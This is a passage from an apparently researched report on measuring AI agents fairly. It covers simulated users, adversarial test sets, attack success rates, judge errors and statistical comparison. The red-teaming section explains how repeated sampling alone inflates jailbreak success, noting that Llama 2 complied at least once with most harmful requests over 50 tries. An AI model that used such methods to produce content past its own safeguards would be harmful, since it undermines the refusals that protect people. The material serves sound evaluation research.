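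Individual fidelity measures how closely each simulated user matches the person it represents. A language model checks whether the simulated user kept that person's goal, constraints, writing style and standards for judging the work.

Zhou and colleagues tested six simulators on 351 real sessions. Four of them are shown here, with scores out of 100:

| Simulator | Ranking agreement | Population behaviour | Individual fidelity |
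|---|---|---|---|
| Profile-based, Claude Sonnet 5 | 47 | 87 | 83 |
| SimulatorArena's | 57 | 79 | 74 |
| Profile-based, GPT-5.6 Terra | 42 | 73 | 84 |
| τ²-bench's | 33 | 82 | 74 |

None of the six simulators led at every level. The ranking scores matter most for comparing systems. They reflect how many of the 36 possible pairs of the nine agents each simulator put in the right order. SimulatorArena's simulator had a τ of 0.67, which means it ordered 30 pairs correctly and reversed six, assuming no ties. The Sonnet 5 simulator had a τ of 0.44 and reversed ten, although it resembled real users more closely at both other levels.

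The new suite detected all ten faults, but the same researchers designed both the suite and the faults. One fault made simulated users stop early. This raised the suite's population score because the undamaged simulator wrote more messages than real people did, so stopping early made it look more natural. The check on constraints detected this fault, but it scored the undamaged version higher in only 56% of pairs. The same language model also labelled the real and the simulated reactions, so any bias it has could make the two rankings look more alike than they are. Building a web app is a different kind of task from changing a flight, so the simulators might rank differently in customer service.

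### What simulation does well

Simulated users are still useful because they are cheap. In Jain and Sandhu's tests, the open model Gemma-31B followed all its instructions in about 84.5% of conversations and cost less than two cents per conversation. StressSim runs 20 trial conversations per task, or 1,000 for each agent on a set of 50 tasks. At Gemma's price, the user's side of those conversations would cost about $17.50, though StressSim's three-part user would cost more. Few developers could hire people for 1,000 conversations every time they changed an agent.

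Simulation is also repeatable in a way that tests with people aren't, because a person who has already done a task knows what comes next. With simulated users, a tester can run the same set-up before and after a fix, or add a single difficult behaviour and keep everything else the same.

In some settings, simulated ratings also follow human ones fairly well. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) describes SimulatorArena's data as 909 maths tutoring and document-writing conversations, each rated by the person who took part. According to *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* (2026), simulators with user profiles reach a rank correlation of about 0.7 with such ratings. That is probably enough to tell a good assistant from a poor one, but less helpful for comparing two of similar quality.

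This kind of test can't measure some things at all, such as whether customers would leave. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that the simulated user in τ-bench can't decline its goal. An agent that would drive half its customers to another shop can still score well, because the simulated customers keep talking.

### Typical or only possible

Suppose StressSim finds a simulated user with whom an agent always fails, but no real customer has ever behaved that way. Whether the failure matters depends on what the tester wants to claim.

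Forecasting how often the agent will fail requires typical users. If pᵤ is the share of customers who behave in way u, and fᵤ is the agent's failure rate with them, the overall failure rate is the sum of pᵤ × fᵤ over all the ways of behaving. If 2% of customers digress and the agent fails with 60% of them, this adds only 1.2 percentage points to the overall failure rate. If 30% write very short messages and the agent fails with 10% of them, this adds 3 points. An automatic search looks for ways of behaving with a high fᵤ and doesn't estimate pᵤ.

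A claim that the agent has a fault needs much less support. An agent that cancels a confirmed booking without asking has done something wrong, even if few customers would trigger it. Past frequency is an especially poor guide to what malicious users will do, because they choose their behaviour. Once one person finds a way to get an undeserved refund, others can copy it.

Possibility alone is too weak a standard, because a user could type almost anything. A reasonable middle course is to count a failure if someone with the same goal and knowledge could plausibly have sent the simulated user's messages, and if the agent had what it needed to succeed. To check plausibility, the tester could show several people the Lucky Star conversation up to the point where the agent moved the booking to Monday, and ask what they would type next. If nearly all of them asked for the Sunday table back, the final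 failure would depend on an unusual reply, though the unrequested cancellation would still count as a fault.

Some difficult behaviour is quite ordinary. Shim and colleagues made a cooperative simulated user more difficult by adding incomplete messages, but "Daiki Johnson 80273" resembles "Book train, 2", and nearly a third of people's messages in the τ-bench experiment had three words or fewer. In this respect, the supposedly difficult user may be closer to the average customer than the cooperative one is. There is less evidence that frequent outbursts are realistic, since words of frustration appeared in only 1.3% of people's messages on the 50-task subset. However, those people were playing a part and had no money of their own at stake.

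### Checks before trusting a result

A tester can find most of these problems before publishing a score:

1. Read the failed conversations and decide whether the agent, the user or the task caused each failure. Read some of the successes too, since the user may have made them easy. Hide the agents' names while doing this.

2. Use records instead of a language model's judgment where possible. If the user claims to have done something, look for the function call. Count how much the user reveals before the agent asks.

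3. Plant a few faults. Tell the simulator to approve everything, to stop halfway or to favour one agent, and see whether the quality measures fall. A measure that rises will select the wrong users.

4. Repeat the comparison with a different simulator, using the same one for every agent each time. If the agents change places, the result depends on the simulator. If they don't, both simulators may still share a fault such as excessive politeness.

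5. Have people complete a smaller set of tasks with every agent. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* recommends including every domain and both easy and hard tasks, and checking whether the agents keep the same order. If the system will serve people who speak different dialects, recruit some of each and report their results separately.

6. Start again after changing the simulator's prompt. When the Sim2Real researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and express doubt, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, when people's rate was 6%, and the average gap between simulated and human success rates grew from 18 to 29 points.

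## Choosing test inputs that do not favour one system

Suppose systems A and B each mishandle 10% of ordinary requests, and their mistakes are unrelated. A tester collects 100 requests that A got wrong and gives them to both systems. If A always gives the same output for the same input, it fails all 100, while B fails about ten. B looks better only because the tester chose requests that A had already failed.

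This bias is smaller when the systems share more weaknesses. If B failed on exactly the same requests as A, there would be no bias. Randomness in A's output also reduces the bias. If A's failures were completely random, with a one in ten chance on any request, A would pass about 90 of the 100 requests on a second run. A tester should therefore run every chosen input again and score the new response. Otherwise, A's score will include the random failures that caused those inputs to be chosen.

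### Tests built around one model

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured this bias with 18 language models and four English datasets. Two of the datasets ask whether one sentence follows from another, and the other two contain multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. The researchers picked one model at a time as the adversary and used an algorithm called AFLite to remove the questions that this model found easy:

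1. The adversary, partly trained on the task, turns each question into a list of numbers.
2. AFLite trains many simple classifiers on random portions of the training data in this form.
3. It removes the test questions that most of the classifiers answer correctly, and repeats the process until there is little left to remove.

All 18 models, now fully trained on the task, then answered the remaining questions.

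Filtering with stronger adversaries produced harder tests. On MNLI, a sentence-pair dataset with three possible answers, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest adversary, none scored above 45%, and guessing would give about 33%. The models' ranking also changed with the adversary. Almost every model fell, usually by several places, when the test was filtered with its own pretrained version, and none rose.

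Some of this disorder is noise. When all the scores lie between 35% and 45%, a handful of questions can change a model's rank, as Phang and colleagues acknowledge. But if noise were the only cause, some models would have moved up in rank on their own tests.

Filtering with strong adversaries also kept more of the questions on which human annotators had disagreed. Some of these questions may be hard, but others may be ambiguous or labelled with the wrong answer. An automatic search for altered utterances could also select ambiguous or mislabelled examples.

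The results were similar when people wrote the questions. Annotators for the ANLI dataset saw a model's answers as they worked and had an incentive to fool it. RoBERTa-Large was the adversary in two of the three rounds. On the questions from those rounds, most other models scored at about chance, but RoBERTa-Large scored well below chance, which reflects how the annotators chose the questions. This evidence is more limited because only two of the models in the study had served as adversaries for such datasets.

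The largest of these models had 1.5 billion parameters, and all of them predate today's chatbots, so the effect may differ in size for current systems. The bias itself doesn't depend on the type of model, though, and StressSim's instructions for simulated users likewise harmed the agents they were developed against most.

Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, objects instead to reading such scores as measures of ability. If a system ever makes mistakes, a tester can collect enough of them to build a test on which it scores zero. A careful human annotator could score zero too, because annotators often disagree as a matter of judgment, and a tester could collect the questions on which that annotator differs from the majority. Bowman found a paper that cited the ANLI results as evidence that language models ignore negation. The results can't support that claim, because ANLI's annotators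 were looking for examples that the models got wrong. He treats comparing one model with another as a largely separate question, which Phang and colleagues studied.

Montazeralghaem and Allan's tests of recommenders mostly escape both objections, because their rules for editing answers didn't target any particular system.

### A fixed set, separate searches or a shared pool

The choice of inputs can change which system fails more often, as this example with invented numbers shows. A tester searches for difficult inputs against system A and against system B, then reruns all of them on both systems. On the inputs found against A, A fails 70% of the time and B fails 40%. On the inputs found against B, A fails 30% of the time and B fails 60%.

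| Inputs used for the comparison | A fails | B fails | Looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 found against A | 70% | 40% | B |
| 100 found against B | 30% | 60% | A |
| Each system's own 100 | 70% | 60% | B |
| Pool of 100 from each | 50% | 50% | Neither |
| Pool of 150 from A and 50 from B | 60% | 45% | B |

A fixed test set gives every system the same inputs, and the scores show which system handles those inputs better. The comparison is fair if the tester chose the inputs without reference to any of the systems, for example by applying a rule to recorded conversations. If the inputs are a random sample of what real users type, the scores also estimate how often each system will fail in use. The comparison is misleading if the inputs came from one system's failures, as in the table's first two rows, or if one developer has trained on the published set. Results on a fixed set also go out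 of date. Bowman reports that on one of Jia and Liang's sets of misleading paragraphs, the best of the original models had an F1 score of 39, and a model from 2019 reached 69.

Adaptive tests with equal search budgets show how easily a determined tester can make each system fail. They suit tests that simulate malicious users, who also adapt to the system they are using. But 20 trial conversations with each system may not be equal effort. If the tester developed the search method on system A, it may find A's weaknesses faster. Conversations with one system may also be longer, so the tester has to decide whether to equalise the number of conversations, the amount of text or the cost. The inputs also differ between systems, so one system may face more invalid ones. If a tenth of the inputs found against A are impossible to answer correctly, and none of those found against system B are, the comparison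 favours B.

A pooled test gives every system the inputs found against any of them, so it shows which system handles all the known weaknesses best. Phang and colleagues similarly suggest filtering questions with several different models as adversaries, or weighting the questions that each adversary selects. They expect this to reduce the disadvantage to any one model, but not the excess of disputed questions.

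A pool can still be unfair because of what goes into it. In the table's last row, B looks better only because the tester put in three times as many inputs from A. Equal quotas fix that, but if three of four systems come from one company and share weaknesses, three quarters of the pool may still favour the fourth. A system released after the pool closes has an advantage over all of them, because nobody searched for its failures.

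One way round this is to compare A and B only on inputs found against other systems, C and D. The tester then has fewer inputs, and C may still resemble A more than it resembles B. If the tester publishes the failure rates for each source of inputs as well as the average, readers can check whether the ranking of A and B depends on the source.

### Potency and resilience

An attack that produces many faulty inputs can look powerful because systems are marked as failing on questions whose recorded answer is wrong. In *Evaluating adversarial attacks against multiple fact verification systems*, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues proposed two scores that account for this. They tested six programs that check claims against Wikipedia. Each program decides whether the evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is insufficient. If it answers "supports" or "refutes", it must also find the right sentences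 as evidence.

Let c(a) be the share of attack a's inputs that are correct, meaning grammatical, properly labelled and within the rules of the task. Let f(s, a) be system s's score on that attack, from 0 to 1. Then

potency(a) = c(a) × average over systems of [1 − f(s, a)]

resilience(s) = sum over attacks of [c(a) × f(s, a)] / sum over attacks of c(a)

An attack's potency is the average amount by which systems fall short of a perfect score on its inputs, scaled down if many of those inputs are faulty. A system's resilience is its average score, with more weight on attacks that produce more correct inputs. Thorne and colleagues estimated c(a), the share of an attack's inputs that are correct, by checking about 100 inputs from each attack.

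They used five attacks. One applied 61 hand-written rules, such as changing "X is a Y" to "There exists a Y called X". Three used SEARs, a method that looks for rewordings that change a model's answer and turns them into general rules, such as replacing "movie" with "film". The fifth substituted synonyms and then translated the sentence into another language and back. These are the results, in percent, with the scores of three of the six systems:

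| Attack | Correct inputs | Average loss | Potency | Transformer | NSMN | HexaF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 89.5 | 63.2 | 56.5 | 56.4 | 48.9 | 45.3 |
| SEARs, from all of NSMN's predictions | 62.5 | 57.8 | 36.2 | 58.3 | 47.9 | 50.2 |
| SEARs, from a sample of them | 55.0 | 53.9 | 29.7 | 62.7 | 53.4 | 55.1 |
| SEARs, from a program that rates sentiment | 50.0 | 47.4 | 23.7 | 68.7 | 64.6 | 62.9 |
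| Synonyms and translation | 34.0 | 65.6 | 22.3 | 44.2 | 39.4 | 35.6 |

The attack with synonyms and translation caused the largest loss, but only 34% of its inputs were correct, so its potency was 0.34 × 65.6, or 22.3. Unaltered claims had a potency of 43.5 by the same formula.

The Transformer's resilience is 58.7, which is the sum of its weighted scores (170.7) divided by the sum of the weights (2.91), where the weights are the correctness rates as fractions. NSMN's resilience is 51.1, although NSMN came first in the original competition and the Transformer came fourth.

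Thorne and colleagues used NSMN's own predictions to generate two of the attacks. NSMN scored about 2 points lower than HexaF on both of these, but beat it on the other three. Each attack had only 1,000 test claims, so chance could explain gaps this small. But we would also expect this pattern from a bias against the targeted system, and neither score corrects for that. The Transformer's advantage over NSMN is better supported. It led on all five attacks, and its resilience would still be higher without the two aimed at NSMN, at 57.5 to 51.5.

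Part of that advantage comes from often answering that there was not enough information. That answer earns full credit more easily because it needs no supporting sentences.

The formulas also adjust only partly for faulty inputs. Suppose half of an attack's inputs have the wrong label, and a perfect system answers every input correctly. The system scores 50%, so the attack's potency is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%, though the attack exposed no fault in the system. Discarding the faulty inputs would give the correct potency of zero. Potency is therefore a substitute for checking every input when there are too many to check.

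### What an attack success rate estimates

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave, and testers often report the share of attempts that worked as an attack success rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that these rates often don't support the conclusions people draw from them. They set two conditions for comparing the rates. The underlying quantities must be comparable (conceptual coherence), and the rates must measure those quantities accurately (measurement validity). A medical trial that compared two-year survival under a new drug with three-year survival under the old one would break the first condition, however many patients took part.

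The number of attempts can create the same mismatch. If an attack has a probability p of working each time, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of K attempts works is

1 − (1 − p)^K

A system that fails 10% of the time on each attempt has about an 88% chance of failing at least once in 20 independent attempts. A second system that fails 20% of the time but faces only one attempt has a 20% chance of failing. The first system looks far worse, although it fails half as often per attempt. Given 20 attempts too, the second system would fail at least once about 99% of the time.

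Chouldechova and colleagues found this mismatch in a comparison of two jailbreaks, which are methods for getting a model to comply with a request it should refuse. The jailbreaks had published success rates of 89% and 31% against the same Llama 2 model. The first drew 392 responses to each request and counted the best one, while the second drew only one. If each response has a 1% chance of being harmful, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 392 will be.

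They then sent Llama 2 7B the same harmful requests 50 times each, with no jailbreak and with its output randomness set high. It complied at least once with 83% of the requests. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreaks reached 88% on this model, also counting any success among about 50 attempts. The comparison is rough because the two studies used slightly different judges, but repetition could account for most of that jailbreak's apparent success.

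Even when both systems get the same number of attempts, their ranking can depend on what that number is. Suppose system A fails 10% of the time in every scenario, while system B always fails in 20% of scenarios and never in the rest. With one attempt per scenario, A fails in 10% of scenarios and B in 20%. With 20 attempts, A fails at least once in 88% of scenarios, and B still fails in 20%. A shop worried about ordinary customers would probably prefer A, while one whose attackers can keep trying might prefer B. The tester should report failure rates for several numbers of attempts.

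The real models showed a milder version of this. Raising the randomness of Llama 2's output left the single-attempt success rate at about 20% for most settings, but increased the chance of at least one success in 49 attempts. More requests now had a small chance of success instead of almost none, and repeated attempts magnified that difference.

### When the judge is wrong more often about one system

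A judge, whether a person or a program, may miss real failures and may also raise false alarms. Let α be a system's true failure rate, t the share of real failures that the judge catches, and v the share of acceptable outputs that it wrongly marks as failures. On average, the reported rate is

r = tα + v(1 − α)

Suppose two systems both fail 20% of the time, and a judge catches 90% of the failures in each. If the judge also wrongly flags 5% of the first system's acceptable outputs, that system's measured failure rate is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8, or 22%. If it wrongly flags 15% of the second system's acceptable outputs, the measured rate is 30%, an eight-point gap caused entirely by the judge's different false alarm rates.

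A judge can be equally accurate on two systems and still make one look worse than the other. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, both systems fail half the time and the judge is right 80% of the time about each, but it reports failure rates of 46% and 60%. These figures imply that it catches 76% of the first system's failures and wrongly flags 16% of its successes, compared with 90% and 30% for the second.

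A tester who knows t and v for each system can reverse the calculation:

α = (r − v) / (t − v)

This correction gives 20% for both systems in the first example, but the result depends heavily on the error rates. If the tester believed the second system's false-alarm rate was 10% instead of 15%, its corrected figure would be 25%. To estimate the rates, people have to label a sample of each system's outputs, including outputs the judge accepted.

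The choice of judge can reverse the ranking of real systems. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which, with a rule-based judge, one jailbreak had a success rate of 24% against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% and 36%. The same study reported that the judges often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive way of responding safely for harmful behaviour.

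Invalid inputs can distort the comparison even if the judge makes no mistakes. One set of supposedly harmful requests included a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the set's ten requests about political activities against the policy they were meant to break, and found that one clearly broke it, seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed. On inputs like these, a system that refuses harmless questions looks safer than one that answers them.

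### What to hold constant

In a comparison of tool agents, the tester should keep these the same for every agent:

- The user simulator, including its model, prompt and sampling settings. Changing only its model can shift an agent's success rate.
- The task information, both what the simulated user knows and what the agent can see. An agent with the shop's policy in its prompt has an easier job than one that must look it up.
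- The turn limit, and what counts towards it. If function calls count, a careful agent that checks more records will run out of steps sooner.
- The tools. An agent that can transfer difficult customers to a human has a way out that another may lack.
- The system settings, such as the operator's instructions, the randomness of the output and the amount of reasoning allowed.
- The judge and its written criteria, with its error rates measured separately for each agent.

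The number of attempts and the rule for combining them belong on the same list.

Identical settings can still favour one agent. Instructions written for one model may work poorly for another, and the same simulator may produce easier conversations for one agent than for another. Testers need equal settings to support a claim about models, but they need each developer's own instructions and safeguards to support a claim about products.

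Sometimes the test materials have to differ. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of measuring toxic language in a system for Canada, where English and French need different test sentences but should share the same definition of toxic language.

### ImpactBench and its fixed simulator

In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) followed much of this list when they compared how ten models' behaviour might affect their users. They used 809 criteria, which might include whether a model encourages users to reason for themselves or avoids flattering them. Each criterion has six scenarios, three with a teenage user and three with an adult. They tested every model on all 4,854 scenarios, producing 48,540 conversations.

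Claude Sonnet 5 played the user in every conversation, with the same prompts, settings and six-turn limit for every model. It was instructed to try to cause a failure and to pursue set objectives on particular turns, such as contesting the model's last reply. Its exact words varied with the model's answers. In a trial on 48 scenarios, repeated conversations differed in which objectives they covered 6.1% of the time with the planned turns and 18.9% without them.

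The scenarios in this test are fixed. The simulator adapts during a conversation, but nobody searched for the scenarios that did most harm to a particular model. This removes the bias described at the start of this section, though another may remain. The simulator, Claude Sonnet 5, and the judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, were also among the ten models tested. On the criteria for helpful behaviour, the top three were GPT-5.6 Terra (75.1%), GPT-5.6 Luna (74.9%) and Claude Sonnet 5 (73.0%). They may be the best models, but we can't rule out from the published scores that the judge or the simulator favoured models from its own company. Repeating part of the test with a simulator and judge from other companies would help to show whether this happened.

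The judge agreed with the majority of human experts in 83.3% of the cases used to compare them. This figure combines results across the models tested, so it doesn't show whether the judge was wrong more often about some models than others. The judge assessed 240 conversations three times each and gave the same verdict every time for 82.5% of them.

The choice of scenarios also affected the ranking of the top systems. Terra led Luna by only 0.2 points on helpful behaviour, and leaving out either one of two benchmarks, from the 26 included, put Luna ahead. On avoiding harmful behaviour, Luna ranked second when every conversation had equal weight but fourth when every benchmark had equal weight.

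Each model in ImpactBench had only one conversation per scenario, so a model that always fails in half the scenarios and one that fails half the time in all of them would both score about 50%. ImpactBench therefore can't show how consistent a model is, or how well it would do against someone who keeps restarting the same conversation. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues note that its confidence intervals also leave out the uncertainty from rerunning the simulator or the judge.

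## From scores to a ranking

Fair inputs and equal conditions don't settle which system wins, because the arithmetic can also decide it. With the losses worked out, these are Montazeralghaem and Allan's hit@1 scores on OpenDialKG before and after added detail:

| System | Original | Detail added | Absolute loss | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReDial model | 0.0117 | 0.0008 | 0.0109 | 93% |
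| KBRD | 0.2271 | 0.1119 | 0.1152 | 51% |
| KGSF | 0.2220 | 0.0864 | 0.1356 | 61% |

The ReDial model has the smallest absolute drop in score but the largest relative drop. KBRD has the smallest relative drop and the highest score after the edit.

### Three ways to measure a loss

If p is the score before the edit and p' the score after it, the absolute loss is p − p'. It gives the net number of extra users per hundred who get a wrong first pick because of the edit, which is about 1 for the ReDial model, 12 for KBRD and 14 for KGSF. The loss cannot exceed p, so it is small for a system that is seldom right and zero for one that is always wrong.

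The relative loss, (p − p')/p, corrects for this, but it is unstable when p is small and undefined when p is zero. The ReDial model's 93% loss is probably a fall from about 15 correct picks to one. With three correct picks instead of one, the loss would have been 80%. Sharma and colleagues report that StressSim lowered task completion by an average of 70% across nine combinations of agent and benchmark. This figure appears to be the relative loss in pass^4, which averages 69% over eight of them. The relative loss is undefined for the ninth, GPT-5.4 nano on the airline tasks, because its pass^4 was already zero with the standard user.

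The relative loss also depends on how much of the list the tester counts. On hit@10, added detail lowers KBRD's score by 40% and KGSF's by 54%, but the ReDial model's by only 3%, from 0.0367 to 0.0355. The ReDial model therefore has the smallest relative loss when the first ten picks count, though it has the largest when only the first pick does.

A third option is the conditional loss, which is the share of items the system first got right and then got wrong. Let a be the number of items it got right both times, b the number it got right only before the edit, and c the number it got right only afterwards. Then

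conditional loss = b / (a + b)

relative loss = (b − c) / (a + b)

The conditional loss is never smaller than the relative loss, and it can be much larger, because an edit can turn wrong picks into right ones as well as right ones into wrong ones. Suppose a system gets 100 items right, and a harmless rewording breaks 40 of them but makes 35 others come out right. The relative loss is 5% and the conditional loss is 40%, and the 35 gains don't help users who run into the 40 broken items.

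Montazeralghaem and Allan's paper gives only totals, so we can only put limits on the conditional loss. With added detail, the loss is between 51% and 100% for KBRD and between 61% and 100% for KGSF, so either system could have the smaller loss.

Like agreement between outputs, the conditional loss requires repeated runs on the original input for comparison. Two systems will also have answered different original items correctly, and a weak system may have answered only the easy ones correctly. Comparing the systems only on items both got right fixes this, but leaves fewer items.

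Someone choosing a recommender should look first at the score after the edit, since users experience that level of performance, not the loss. The conditional loss is more useful to a developer who wants to know how often an edit disturbs a system that was working.

### How much of the difference is noise

Another set of conversations would have given slightly different scores. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger population of possible questions. For a score p on n independent right-or-wrong items, the standard error is

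SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

and the 95% confidence interval is p ± 1.96 × SE. If the OpenDialKG test had 1,180 items, which is only an inference from rounding, a score of 0.22 has a standard error of 0.012 and an interval from 0.196 to 0.244.

For the difference between two separate scores near 0.22, the margin is about 3.3 points. This is what it implies for the two stronger systems on OpenDialKG:

- The drops after added detail, 11.5 points for KBRD and 13.6 for KGSF, are far larger than the margin.
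- None of the changes after rewording, reversal or contradiction exceeds it. The largest is KBRD's rise of 1.4 points after contradiction.
- KBRD's lead of 0.5 points on the original answers is well within it.
- After added detail, KBRD leads by 2.5 points. The margin is smaller for lower scores, about 2.4 points here, so this lead only just exceeds it.
- KGSF's loss is 2.0 points larger than KBRD's, but that comparison involves four uncertain scores and has a margin of 4.1 points.

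So there is some evidence that KBRD scores higher than KGSF after detail is added, but not that its score drops less. The gap between their relative drops is also small enough that it could be noise.

The simple interval becomes unreliable when a test is small or nearly all the answers are right or wrong. In simulations from *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025), intervals that should have contained the true score 95% of the time contained it only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions. If an agent completes all 50 tasks in a test, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the agent were certain to complete another 50. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives that Bowyer and colleagues recommend, runs from 93% to 100%. For the ReDial model's single hit after added detail, the simple interval extends below zero, while the Wilson interval runs from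 0.01% to about 0.45%. For a score of 0.22 on 1,180 items, the two methods agree to within about a tenth of a percentage point.

### Comparing systems item by item

The margins above treat every score as if it came from a separate set of conversations. When every system gets the same items, the tester can compare the systems item by item. Here are invented results for two systems on 400 dialogues, each with an original and an altered answer. A system succeeds on a dialogue only if it succeeds on both versions.

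| | B succeeds | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 200 | 48 |
| A fails | 28 | 124 |

System A succeeds on 62% of the dialogues and System B on 57%. If the two scores came from separate dialogues, the interval for the difference would run from −1.8 to 11.8 points, and we couldn't say which system was better.

But 324 of the dialogues don't distinguish the systems, because both succeeded or both failed. McNemar's test uses only the other 76. If the systems were equally good, these disagreements should split about evenly. With b dialogues that only A got right and c that only B got right, the test statistic is

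(b − c)² / (b + c)

which here is 20²/76, or 5.26. A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, so A's lead is unlikely to be chance. The paired interval for the difference runs from 0.8 to 9.2 points. When there are few disagreements, the tester should calculate the exact binomial probability of the split instead.

Miller calls the gain in precision "free" because it needs no extra data. The gain is larger when the same items are hard for both systems. In one of his examples, a correlation of 0.5 between the systems' scores reduces the variance of the difference by a third.

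The same test can compare one system's results before and after an edit. If the total was 1,180, rewording reduced KBRD's hits from 268 to 253. If those 15 items were the only ones to change, the effect of rewording is almost certainly real. If 60 items went from right to wrong and 45 from wrong to right, chance could easily explain the drop. The published scores are the same in both cases, which is a good reason to publish results for every item.

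Pairing can also show that an apparent lead isn't real. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) reports that graders accepted 9.5% of the work of two agents and 21.4% of a third's. The study then compared the agents on the 70 prompts for which all three had grades. Disagreements split evenly for every pair of agents, and none of the differences was significant. An even split means equal acceptance rates on those prompts, so the third agent's lead must come from other prompts or from an error in the figures.

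### Repeated runs and related conversations

When a system's output is random, a single run per item adds noise of its own. Let V be the variance in difficulty between items, W the average variance between runs of one item, K the number of runs per item and n the number of items. Miller shows that the variance of the average score is

(V + W/K) / n

Adding items reduces both parts of the variance, while adding runs per item reduces only the second. If the chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across items, V is 1/12 and W is 1/6. Compared with one run per item, two runs then reduce the variance by a third and four runs by half, but no number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds.

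Miller also calculates the smallest difference that a test can detect four times out of five. With 198 questions, running each question ten times instead of once lowers this difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Under his illustrative assumptions, it is about 13 points for the four runs of 89 MultiWOZ tasks by Shim and colleagues. Miller advises against reducing the randomness of the system's output to steady the scores, because this changes the system under test.

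Repeated runs of an item are not new items. *DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, runs 60 test items with three random seeds each and analyses the results as 60 clusters, not 180 independent observations. Several altered answers from one dialogue need the same treatment, since a system that misreads the context will probably fail on all of them. If each dialogue supplies m altered answers, and the results within a dialogue have a correlation of r, then N answers carry as much information as

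N / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent ones. With four answers per dialogue and a correlation of 0.5, 400 answers are worth 160, and the true standard error is about 1.6 times what the simple formula gives. Miller found a larger effect on a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, where grouping the questions by passage raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. If some of the 1,180 OpenDialKG items came from the same dialogues, the intervals calculated above are too narrow.

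One practical remedy is the bootstrap, in which the tester draws whole dialogues at random with replacement, recalculates the difference between the systems, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, resamples whole clusters in this way. The bootstrap needs a reasonable number of dialogues, though. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations, both the bootstrap and the usual correction for clusters gave intervals that were too narrow on small tests, while a Bayesian model of the clusters did well.

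### Testing many differences at once

A 5% significance level allows one false alarm in 20 comparisons of equal systems. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) reports a simulation of four equally good models. At least one of the six pairs of models appeared to differ in 19% of the trials.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 0.05 threshold by m, the number of comparisons. Holm's method is less strict but gives the same guarantee. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/m, the next smallest with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. Mandujano Reyes applied both methods to six real models that had answered the same 1,497 questions. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction and three afterwards. One of those three was not significant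 under another defensible method.

KBRD's lead over KGSF after added detail has a p-value of about 0.04 by the unpaired calculation. The comparison between the two systems covers five versions of the OpenDialKG answers, so the Bonferroni threshold is 0.01, and the lead is not significant at that level. The drops after added detail would be well below the threshold.

The correction has to cover every comparison the tester made, including those left out of the published table. Trying absolute loss, relative loss, hit@1 and hit@10 and then reporting the most favorable result also raises the risk of a false alarm. The tester can avoid this by naming one main measure before running the systems. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a study of coding agents, labels its analyses with terms such as planned, exploratory or added after the runs.

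### Averages and worst cases

A test with several kinds of difficult user gives several scores, and the way the tester combines them can also change the winner. These are two agents' success rates in Shim and colleagues' MultiWOZ test, as percentages of the same agent's rate with cooperative users:

| Agent | Unavailable requests | Digression | Impatience | Incomplete messages | Mean | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
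| Qwen3-235B | 80.2 | 73.7 | 89.2 | 89.8 | 83.2 | 73.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 87.5 | 78.9 | 75.9 | 77.6 | 80.0 | 75.9 |

Qwen has the better mean score, but Llama has the better worst-case score. The mean is useful for forecasting how a system will do with a mixed group of users, while the worst case is useful for promising that no group will get very poor service. But the lowest of several noisy scores tends to be lower than the true minimum, and 89 tasks are far too few to establish the 2.2-point difference here.

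The mean gives each behaviour a weight of one quarter, which is unlikely to match how often each occurs in any real shop. If 40% of difficult users asked for unavailable services, 40% digressed and the other two behaviours made up 10% each, Llama would lead by 81.9 to 79.5. The order also changed when Shim and colleagues included 143 simpler tasks, with Llama ahead on both the mean (87.6 to 85.3) and the worst case (85.4 to 80.0).

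All these comparisons use relative rates, which favour Llama because it starts from a lower score. Qwen completed more tasks than Llama with every kind of user, in both the smaller and the larger set, so no choice of weights can reverse that order. A shop choosing between the two therefore has little reason to consider Llama's smaller relative losses.

Weights matter more when neither system does better with every kind of user. Shim and colleagues trained a small model on each of two mixtures of simulated users, one with equal shares of the four difficult behaviours and one with double the share of incomplete messages. The equal mixture gave a slightly higher average success rate (86.9% against 86.6%), but a lower rate for the weakest group (78.4% against 82.3%). Shim and colleagues consider equal weights a reasonable default, but suggest more training on some kinds of user if a service has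 to meet a minimum standard for everyone. In an evaluation, the tester can publish the separate scores so that readers can apply their own weights.

### Conversations missing from the score

Discarding invalid conversations can bias a single system's score. It can also change a ranking, because the filter may remove a larger share of one system's failures than of another's.

Let s be the true success rate, k₁ the share of successful conversations that pass the filter and k₂ the share of failed ones. The reported success rate is

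s·k₁ / (s·k₁ + (1 − s)·k₂)

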